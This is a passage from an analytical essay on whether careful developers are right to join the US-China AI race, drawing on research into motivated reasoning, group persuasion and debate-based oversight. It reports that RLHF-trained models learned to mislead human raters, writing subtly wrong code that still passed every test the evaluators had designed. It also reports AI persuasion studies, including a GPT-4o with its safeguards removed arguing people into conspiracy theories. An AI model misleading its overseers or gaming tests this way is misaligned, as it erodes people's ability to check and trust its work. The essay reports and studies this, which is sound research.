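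Abiri doesn't dispute the rivalry, but he asks whether deregulation would help a country win. He argues that it would help only if three conditions hold: the added speed produces a lasting lead, the rules are what slows companies down, and the country ends up safer overall. He questions the first condition, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A lead that disappears so quickly doesn't justify permanently weaker oversight.

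His case is weaker on the second condition. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and findings about cars and power stations may not apply to a company that waits three months for a model review. A supporter of speed could also argue that because the gap is shrinking, America can't risk any delay. They would still need a reason to think that a few months' lead would matter, which is again the premise of lasting influence.

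### Why the rivalry may be real anyway

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Transformer accepts that some people who tell the race story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. The article also has potential conflicts of interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy when it financed two of the research groups that the article says shaped Biden's China policy. Much of the article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the paper doesn't provide independent support for the article's conclusion.

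There is plenty of evidence that the United States and China are rivals in AI. China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, its companies build models nearly as capable as the best American ones, and both countries' armed forces want the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Lawfare argues that the race metaphor leads people to treat every policy choice as a sprint, but accepts that American superiority in AI can have some value and that governments can do much to protect it. And if AGI did bring lasting military dominance, a government would have to take even a small chance of a Chinese project seriously, whoever had first warned about it.

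But competition over factories, exports and weapons doesn't show that either government would keep racing to AGI if the other stopped. Someone can accept that the two countries compete in all these areas and still think that China is following America's lead on AGI. The strategic stakes don't settle this either, but because they make losing worse, they make it more important to know whether America's speed is what keeps China racing.

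Warnings about AI can also feed the loop. In a forum comment, Kulveit, who wrote the essay on the Xhosa prophecy, described how talk of an AI race and talk of AI doom help each other spread. Products of the race, such as ChatGPT, make the danger easier to imagine, and he thinks they probably did more to spread worry than all earlier efforts by safety advocates. In turn, people who hear that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that somebody is bound to build it, may decide that a careful person like themselves should lead the race. He suggested that Musk's fears, by leading to OpenAI, had done more to advance AGI than all the enthusiasts' advocacy up to then. Kulveit offered this as one way to see the matter and didn't claim it was the most useful. Another commenter was frustrated that both camps were gaining attention from premises he rejected.

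A race that began with a false belief can become real, and by then telling either side that the original report was wrong won't help. But the race's origin still affects what might end it. Inspections and visible restraint could work if both sides are racing mainly because they expect the other to, as in the stag hunt, but not if one of them would race regardless. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and to have a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Years of race talk evidently hadn't made cooperation impossible, but neither measure tests whether one country would slow down if it saw the other do so.

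## Do care and intelligence protect against a convenient argument?

The race argument is convenient for people who want to build AI. It gives a researcher who fears the technology a reason to take an interesting, well-paid and prestigious job, and to feel that taking it is the responsible choice. This convenience could make the argument's faults harder to see, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. Experiments suggest that careful and intelligent people have less protection against it than they tend to think.

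### Ideas that relieve an inner conflict

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit writes that most people who build AI know the basic argument that we would struggle to control minds far more powerful than ours, yet they are working to bring such minds closer. Like almost everyone, they also want to see themselves as good. Ideas that let them do so while they keep building relieve this conflict, and Kulveit expects such ideas to spread among them whether or not they are true.

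Kulveit bases this on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which a person can reduce by adopting a third belief that reconciles them. He lists other sources of discomfort, including grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. He expects the pressure to grow as AGI approaches and to be strongest among people who are socially close to its developers.

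Kulveit focuses mainly on successionism, the view that it would be good, heroic or inevitable for AI to replace humanity, but he thinks it is a less common way to resolve the conflict. He lists "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" among the popular ways, which is the third premise of the race argument in its shortest form. He also lists the beliefs that people have to be close to AI development to make it safer and that the risk isn't very high.

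This is a hypothesis, and Kulveit gives no data on who believes the ideas or when they started to. He also deliberately sets aside whether the ideas are true. People who already accept the race argument may be more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, in which case the jobs didn't change their minds. A good test would survey applicants before they knew the outcome and again a year later, and compare those who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed one. If Kulveit is right, the people who got jobs should have moved towards the race argument and the others shouldn't have.

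Ordinary self-interest would produce the same shift, so the survey would also have to measure how worried the applicants were at the start. Kulveit's account implies that the most worried recruits would change their minds the most, because a builder who sees no danger has no conflict to relieve. Self-interest alone would affect recruits whether or not they were worried. Without such a survey, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned what people would want to believe.

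### What a role does to a reader

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students read the same case file from a real trial. Each then privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for a close guess. They then tried to agree on a settlement, and both sides' legal costs rose the longer they took. If they failed, the judge's award determined the payment.

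The researchers assigned the roles of motorcyclist and driver at random. Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and half learned them afterwards. When pairs learned their roles first, the motorcyclist's guess averaged about $18,600 more than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they read the file first, the gap averaged about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

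By the time they bargained, both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake. They differed only in whether they had known which side they wanted to win when they read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this and related experiments that people evaluate information selectively. A bad guess lost the students the bonus, and a failed negotiation cost them more. They were still biased, after less than an hour in an assigned role that they had no reason to care about beyond the money.

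Professionals may do the same. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named the nearby districts it considered comparable, and the districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more than those the boards named. This evidence is weaker because the negotiators weren't randomly assigned to sides, and some may have chosen districts for tactical reasons without believing they were the fairest comparison.

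Someone considering a job at an AI company usually knows which conclusion would let them take it before they have worked through the arguments, much like the students who learned their roles first. But they have also chosen their side, often after years of thought, and the experiment did not test how this kind of bias develops over a career. The bias may fade as a person learns more, or grow as their friends, income and reputation come to depend on the conclusion.

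Warning people about the bias did not reduce it in another version of the lawsuit experiment, where students read a description of self-serving bias after learning their roles. Their guesses about the judge remained as far apart as before, and they were no more likely to settle. They did get better at predicting that their opponent's guess would be biased. They seem to have accepted that the bias exists but assumed that it applied only to the other side.

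This counts against Kulveit's hope that knowing about the pressure can act as a "weak antibody". He suggests pausing whenever an elegant way out of the conflict makes you the hero. The students got a more general warning, so his version might work better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) also found that a different kind of instruction could bring the two sides closer, so the bias can be reduced.

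### Can intelligent people see their own bias?

The students in the lawsuit experiment who recognised bias only in their opponents were showing the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, tested whether intelligence reduces it. They described several well-known biases to university students, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. The students rated how likely they were to make each mistake and how likely the average student was. If a student rated herself at 3 and the average student at 4, her blind spot for that bias would be one point.

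West and colleagues compared students' blind spots with several measures of how well they think. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) lists these measures, which include self-reported SAT scores, the Cognitive Reflection Test (a set of short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong), and questionnaires on how much people enjoy thinking and how willing they are to consider views they disagree with. Students who did better on these measures did not have smaller blind spots, and if anything theirs were slightly larger.

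West and colleagues also tested whether able students were right to think they were less biased than their classmates, a possibility that *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* calls the cognitive sophistication hypothesis. They gave the students problems that reveal the biases. The students' performance was mostly unrelated to their ability or to the size of their blind spots. For instance, students who thought they were unusually resistant to anchoring were generally no more resistant than anyone else.

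West and colleagues found that cognitive ability doesn't help people judge how biased they are. Popular accounts have misreported this as a finding that clever people are more biased. West and colleagues wrote that in most earlier research, people with greater cognitive ability were either less prone to bias than others or about as prone.

Anchoring is also an odd model for the race argument, because nobody wants the irrelevant number to be right. Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's existing opinions, is a closer match. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research in 2013 and found that myside bias had very little relation to intelligence. This is unusual among the biases they study, and it suggests that intelligence protects people least when they already have a view to defend.

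The third premise of the race argument requires a company to make this kind of comparison, between its own carefulness and its rivals'. Even a moderate error could change the decision. In the earlier break-even example, a careful company could add almost 3 points of risk by entering the race and still make the world safer. If it has overestimated its carefulness, and its AI carries a 16% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the limit falls to 1.2 points. A company whose entry adds 2 points would then increase the danger while believing it was reducing it.

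### Numeracy and politically charged data

Some psychologists have gone further and argued that ability can make motivated reasoning worse. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, who circulated *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* in 2013 and published it in 2017. They tested the numerical skill of 1,111 American adults and then showed each of them the results of an invented study. Some saw a trial of a skin cream:

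| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The trial suggests that the cream does harm, because about 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. At a glance the cream seems to work, because far more of its users got better than got worse. Other participants saw the same table with the column headings swapped, so that in their version the cream helped. People with better numerical skills were more likely to get the answer right.

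The remaining participants saw the same numbers, but the rows were labeled as cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it was that the ban had increased crime. People whose politics matched the correct answer were more likely to find it, by 25 percentage points among those with low numerical skill and 45 points among those with high skill.

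Kahan and colleagues explained this by arguing that people use their numerical skill selectively. The table gives a wrong first impression, and people who like that impression accept it, however good they are at arithmetic. People who dislike it look again, but they find the mistake only if they can work out the proportions. Numerate people therefore do well when the first impression is unwelcome and badly when it is welcome, while less numerate people do badly either way. On this account, skill doesn't make anyone worse at the task.

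Later researchers have had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they couldn't reproduce the wider gap among skilled people, and Kahan and Peters responded with a new experiment that did. Persson and colleagues then failed to find the effect in a preregistered replication, in which they committed to an analysis before seeing the data. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Lind and colleagues found the reverse effect in 2022. They showed about 1,000 Swedish adults figures on refugees and crime, and the people with better numerical skills were less inclined to misread the figures in favour of their own outlook.

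The basic finding, that people read the figures more accurately when the right answer suits them, has better support. Lind and colleagues also found it, with a gap of 18 to 20 percentage points. Motivation may not explain the whole gap, because a person who has seen ten good studies in favour of a policy has a sensible reason to look twice at a table that goes against it. The lawsuit experiment is better evidence that wanting a conclusion changes how people read, since its students had no previous opinion about the collision.

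Researchers have established that people judge evidence in ways that favour their own side, that they notice this bias more easily in others than in themselves, and that intelligence does not reliably protect against it. They have not established that intelligence makes the bias worse. None of the experiments tested AI researchers or used arguments about strategy, so they show only that careful people could be wrong about the race argument without noticing.

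### Do incentives change what people believe?

Kulveit is more pessimistic about intelligence than the replications support. He wrote in the comments under Ngo's *What just happened?* in 2026 that money, status and power distort people's beliefs until they conclude that their work does no harm or even helps. "High intelligence is not protective", he added, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. He thinks these people are sincere when they defend their choices, and that hardly anyone decides to help kill everyone for money.

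He also pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for restraint. His own group, the one in Prague that kept its capabilities ideas to itself, had trouble keeping staff and raising money for several years. He thinks that if it had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. A field like this would gradually fill up with people who pursue such ideas, even if nobody in it changed their mind.

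John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, and that he would much rather not die. He accepted that a risky trade can sometimes make sense, but suspected that people who start to weigh one up without feeling alarmed are looking for an excuse. Whenever he notices that mainstream status is attracting him, he said, something in his mind screams "IT'S A TRAP!" He thought people could in principle learn this habit, but that in practice they have to find out the hard way why they need it.

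Another commenter denied that everyone rationalises, arguing that at least one person in the discussion had clearly put survival ahead of money. Kulveit replied that everyone rationalises to some extent, although he knows perhaps a few dozen people who can handle the conflict sensibly. He believes that most others who resist do so by letting fear of catastrophe override everything else they want, which he considers unhealthy and bad for research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices. Ngo mostly agreed but is writing for people who are already close to handling the conflict well, because he thinks a few leaders who resist make it easier for everyone else to resist.

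Ngo writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post that criticised the alignment community's attitude to AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. People seldom volunteer admissions like these, but he is relying on memory and may be wrong about his motives. He has also since become a critic of the companies, which gives him a reason to see his earlier self as compromised.

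Wentworth's claim that he notices the pull can be doubted for the same reason as the students' ratings of their own biases. The income he has passed up is better evidence, though it shows only that money didn't determine his choice. People who refuse to work for AI companies also have friends and readers who admire them for it, and nobody in the discussion explained how to detect the pull of that admiration.

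One commenter suggested that junior researchers copy what the most respected people do without learning why, an explanation that doesn't require greed or ambition. The commenter's example was AI control, a set of methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had worked on control for reasons specific to its situation, and the commenter thought that many of the juniors who followed had wasted their time. If this is right, a mistaken argument can spread through a field even if only a few influential people had a motive to believe it.

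### How a few mistakes can move a whole field

Even if most people in a field resist a bad argument, someone who accepts it may still act on it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people build a weapon or defences against one. Most of the team think it is too dangerous to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the discovery soon becomes widely known.

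Suppose that 20 groups can each take some step that would in fact do harm, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it should. If $p$ is the chance that one group makes the mistake and $n$ is the number of groups, the chance that at least one acts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

If any one of 20 groups can take a harmful step alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take it, then on average 18 groups judge correctly, but the chance that at least one takes the step is about 88%. With five groups, the chance is 41%. With 20 groups that each have only a 1% chance of error, it is 18%.

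The group that acts is also likely to be the one that has made the largest mistake. Suppose 20 groups estimate how much good the step would do, and their estimates are normally distributed around the truth. The average group is then right, but the most optimistic one overestimates the benefit by almost 1.9 standard deviations on average. If any group that expects a benefit goes ahead, whether the step is taken depends almost entirely on the most optimistic group.

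A single group can speed up a whole field in this way if the others respond. For example, one laboratory might decide that it is careful enough to enter the race. Its rivals then see their lead shrink and cut corners or launch products sooner than planned, even though they may have judged the original question well. The curse is weaker where others can undo the step, or where only a few groups can afford to act, as with training the largest AI models, although a small group can still publish a method that all of them use.

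The 88% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same essays, attend the same events and move between the same companies. If all 20 groups always reached the same verdict, the chance that anyone acted would be only 10%, but all 20 would then act together. An intermediate case is a field that is sceptical half the time, when each group has a 1% chance of error, and enthusiastic the other half, when each has a 19% chance. Each group's average chance of error is still 10%, and the chance that at least one acts is about 58%. In all three cases an average of two groups make the mistake, but the more alike the groups think, the more often either none of them acts or many do at once.

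A compelling argument makes the groups' mistakes alike, and it can also make each mistake more likely. If it raises every group's chance of error from 10% to 20%, and their errors remain independent, the chance that at least one acts rises from 88% to 99%. Motivated reasoning could cause an increase this large without any group being careless, since each would only have to be a little too confident that it was the safest group to go ahead.

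The calculation assumes that the step is harmful. If the step would do good but most groups were too timid to take it, it would help that one bold group is enough. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the problem reverses when any one group can block a project, because the most pessimistic group then decides for everyone. So the number of groups that decline to build something is not evidence that building it is wrong, though a single group going ahead is also poor evidence that it is right.

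## How well does persuasiveness track truth?

Persuasiveness is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims persuade people more often than false ones. Psychologists can measure this by choosing questions with known answers and having someone argue for the right answer to some people and for a wrong answer to others. In some experiments the right answer prevails almost every time, and in others it has no advantage.

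### Groups that solve puzzles

In the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, people see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and learn a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, but most people overlook the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back. Usually 10% to 20% of people solve the puzzle when working alone. When Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% solved it.

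Groups might solve puzzles better than individuals because the best argument wins, or because the person who understands the puzzle sounds the most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 42 students in Paris short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The students then read an argument that an earlier participant had given. When it contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right one in 18 of 40 cases. When it contradicted a right answer, they switched in 0 of 35 cases. The arguments were printed and had no phrases like "it's obvious", so the other person's confidence can't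 explain the difference.

In another puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for yes, and 62 of them could then explain it. The more confident people were just as likely to switch. When Trouche and colleagues altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one of 26 people who had the right answer.

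Finally, 22 groups of Swiss students discussed the Linda puzzle face to face. Alone, 22% had solved it, and after the discussion 63% had the answer. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it beforehand, and all 11 adopted that member's answer, even though in five of them everyone else had agreed on the wrong one. (The researchers left out a group that objected, reasonably, that widowed people may be neither married nor unmarried.)

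Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". If each person has a chance $p$ of solving the puzzle alone, and one solver is enough to convince a group of $n$, the group succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.22$ and four people, this is 63%. If the majority decided instead, only 12% of groups of three would get it right. The close match with the Swiss result is partly luck, since three of the successful groups had no solver at the start and worked out the answer together.

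Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. Mercier infers that groups reason better when their members disagree more, because they spend more time evaluating each other's reasons. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that the members need common incentives. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that even specialists underestimated how much group discussion improves reasoning.

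Exchanging reasons seems to be essential for the right answer to spread. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counter-intuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Why the truth wins at puzzles

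A puzzle like the bat and ball is much easier to check than to solve. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10. Someone who would never have found the answer can use this sum to see that 10 cents is wrong, whoever suggests it. The person with the right answer also needs enough time, skill and motivation to demonstrate it.

Confidence matters more when an answer is harder to check. People estimating a quantity, for instance, give more weight to confident opinions. Confidence can mislead people about mathematics too. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs still did. In 2013 Aramovich and Larson found that when only one person had the right answer,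 that person often kept quiet if they weren't sure of it.

### When someone argues for the wrong answer

In most of these experiments, people argued for answers they believed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues assigned advisers to argue for true or false answers regardless of their own beliefs. The questions had two options and covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered alone, exchanged messages with an adviser for up to five minutes, and answered again.

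In one experiment, 263 American adults talked to either another participant or GPT-5 about questions they had answered confidently. Human advisers who disagreed with them persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with 123 students who were unsure of their answers, an AI adviser was no more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

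| Who argued, and to whom | People who switched to a true answer | People who switched to a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier participants, on paper, to students solving puzzles (Trouche and colleagues) | 45% | 0% |
| Another participant, to confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5, to confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4.5, to unsure listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 76% | 82% |
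| An AI hint without reasons, to confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | 25% | 32% |

When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they estimated that a true answer had an advantage of about one percentage point with listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points with listeners who were 90% confident. This was mostly because confident people who were right resisted being talked out of their answers. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

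Human advisers' results also depended on whether they believed what they were saying. Advisers who had to argue against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Those who argued for their own original answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false, a gap that could be due to chance. So true answers may have had an advantage largely because people find it hard to defend something they think is false. Someone who sincerely holds a false belief doesn't have that difficulty, and most people who make the race argument to colleagues probably believe it.

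Feedback made a large difference. In another experiment, with 420 students, an AI argued against an answer that the student had confidently got right. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each of four earlier conversations, the AI persuaded 67% if it had been right every time and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a reliable difference. These students had often resisted the AI's earlier false claims, but they didn't conclude that it was a bad adviser.

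People who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Jones and colleagues didn't pay anyone for accuracy, and they measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so people might do better when more is at stake. But *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that incentivised human persuaders who argued for wrong answers reduced quiz takers' accuracy from about 70% to 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for wrong answers, and raised it more when it argued for right ones.

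### How AI systems persuade

Political opinions seldom have a right answer, but researchers can check the factual claims that people use to support them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and professional fact-checkers who rated a sample of the claims largely agreed with it. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

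The most persuasive of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

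The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the extra claims were more often wrong. The false claims don't seem to have been persuasive because they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also made no difference to persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims.

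In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

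Across 13 groups of persuaders in the 2026 experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations among a few group averages, so the number of claims may not have caused the difference. Listeners were bad at noticing errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The effects also faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered a follow-up survey.

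These were short text conversations between strangers, and the listeners were paid volunteers, not AI researchers reading essays. But a long strategic essay also contains more claims than most readers will check, so its detail could persuade them in a similar way.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 1,092 people. The model moved beliefs in both directions, but 16% of the people it argued out of a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. When the researchers then told the misled people what had happened and had another copy of the model rebut the false claims, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. So people can recover from a persuasive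 falsehood, at least when someone knows which claims were false and corrects them immediately.

### Training on human approval

People can only rate how good a model's answer seems to them, so training on their ratings (RLHF) also rewards answers that seem right but are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers with the correct answers before and after RLHF, and found that models could learn to convince people that wrong answers were right.

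The trained models sometimes wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their code was also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The training resembled the spread of memes, because it repeatedly favoured the answers people liked, and people liked some wrong answers as much as right ones.

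### When it helps to hear both sides

AI systems may soon do work that no person can check directly. One proposed solution is debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. Researchers hope that an honest opponent will point out mistakes the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser.

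Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how well persuasiveness tracks truth using questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more capable advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. A single adviser can also hide the relevant passage, which an opponent in a debate could quote.

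The comparison was partly unfair to consultancy, because it forced advisers to defend answers they might not have chosen. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its answer in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The AI judge was then equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Debate made the judge less likely to follow a wrong choice, but also slightly less likely to follow a right one. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone.

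Two papers give a clearer idea of when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on problems with verifiable answers, debate helped weaker judges assess what stronger models said. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a weakened judge did better if the first debater could reply to the criticism.

Weak judges can struggle to evaluate an adversarial debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models instead worked through their disagreement together, step by step. This improved the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points over debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate. The comparison used only one pair of models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

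Debate also helps human judges, though modestly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they followed a debate, while weaker AI judges failed to correct their mistakes. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but its statistical test did not support this.

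*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which a person accepts a claim from an AI only if it passes a series of checks. The procedure's reliability depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If a false claim has a 30% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has only about a 0.2% chance of passing five, however eloquent the AI is. If its chance of passing each check is 90%, its chance of passing all five is 59%.

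### Long-range arguments about AI

Better arguments tend to win when people can check the reasoning, a capable opponent points out the weak steps, the result comes quickly, and the judge has nothing to gain from either answer. The argument that a careful developer must race only partly meets these conditions.

Readers can check some parts of the argument, such as the figures for chip production or the payoffs in a game. They can't check in the same way whether China would slow down if the United States did, or how much danger a new laboratory would add by hurrying its rivals. The argument depends on those claims, and a reader who has checked the chip figures may trust them too easily.

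Capable opponents have published detailed objections, but these only help people who hear and examine them. Ngo recalls that colleagues almost never challenged alignment researchers who sped up AI. When nearly everyone at a company accepts the race argument, strategy discussions there are more like a consultancy than a debate, even if staff hold them every day.

Feedback on strategic claims is slow and hard to interpret. The investment boom that undermined the overhang argument came years after researchers had started to act on that argument. Nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT, so estimates of its effect are still guesses. Many strategic claims are about a catastrophe or a permanent loss of power, and evidence from such an event would come too late to be useful.

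The people who judge the argument often have a stake in it too, unlike participants in the puzzle experiments, whose careers didn't depend on their answers. A researcher with an offer from an AI company has something to gain, and so does a critic whose reputation rests on opposing the companies. The argument's success among AI researchers is therefore only weak evidence that it is true. The same applies to the case for restraint when it persuades people who already distrust the companies.

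## Does an argument's origin count against it?

The origin of an argument, such as the race argument, has no bearing on whether it is sound. But it can affect how much readers should change their minds when they find the argument convincing, because some sources could make a convincing case for almost anything.

### Validity, soundness and the genetic fallacy

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All mammals breathe air, and whales are mammals, so whales breathe air" is sound. If we replace whales with sharks, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, because sharks aren't mammals. Printing either argument in a whaling company's advertisement would not change whether it is valid or sound.

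The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting or accepting a claim only because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) cites a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, it would be absurd to reject Marx's views because of it. A critic has to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave. Likewise, Sam Altman's use of the race argument to found a company doesn't make the argument unsound, nor is the case for restraint made sound by a critic's refusal of a high salary.

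### When a belief's history undermines it

The history of a belief can still matter to the person who holds it. Kahane writes that if someone decided what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief would be unjustified, because a coin toss has no connection with the truth. A debunking argument extends this reasoning to less obvious cases. Its causal premise is that a certain process explains why a person holds a belief, and its epistemic premise is that this process doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

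Kahane's example of a process that doesn't track the truth is a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. To debunk a researcher's belief in the race argument, a critic might claim that she accepts it because she wants to work at an AI company, and that this would have led her to accept it even if it were false.

The causal premise is hard to establish. Every belief has some causes that are unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have become interested in physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the distorting process explain the belief completely, with no contribution from anything that tracks the truth. The researcher's ambition may only have led her to read about chip production and Chinese policy, and what she read may have convinced her. She may also have started with a bad reason and found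 good ones later. But if her ambition determined which reasons seemed good to her, her belief is still suspect.

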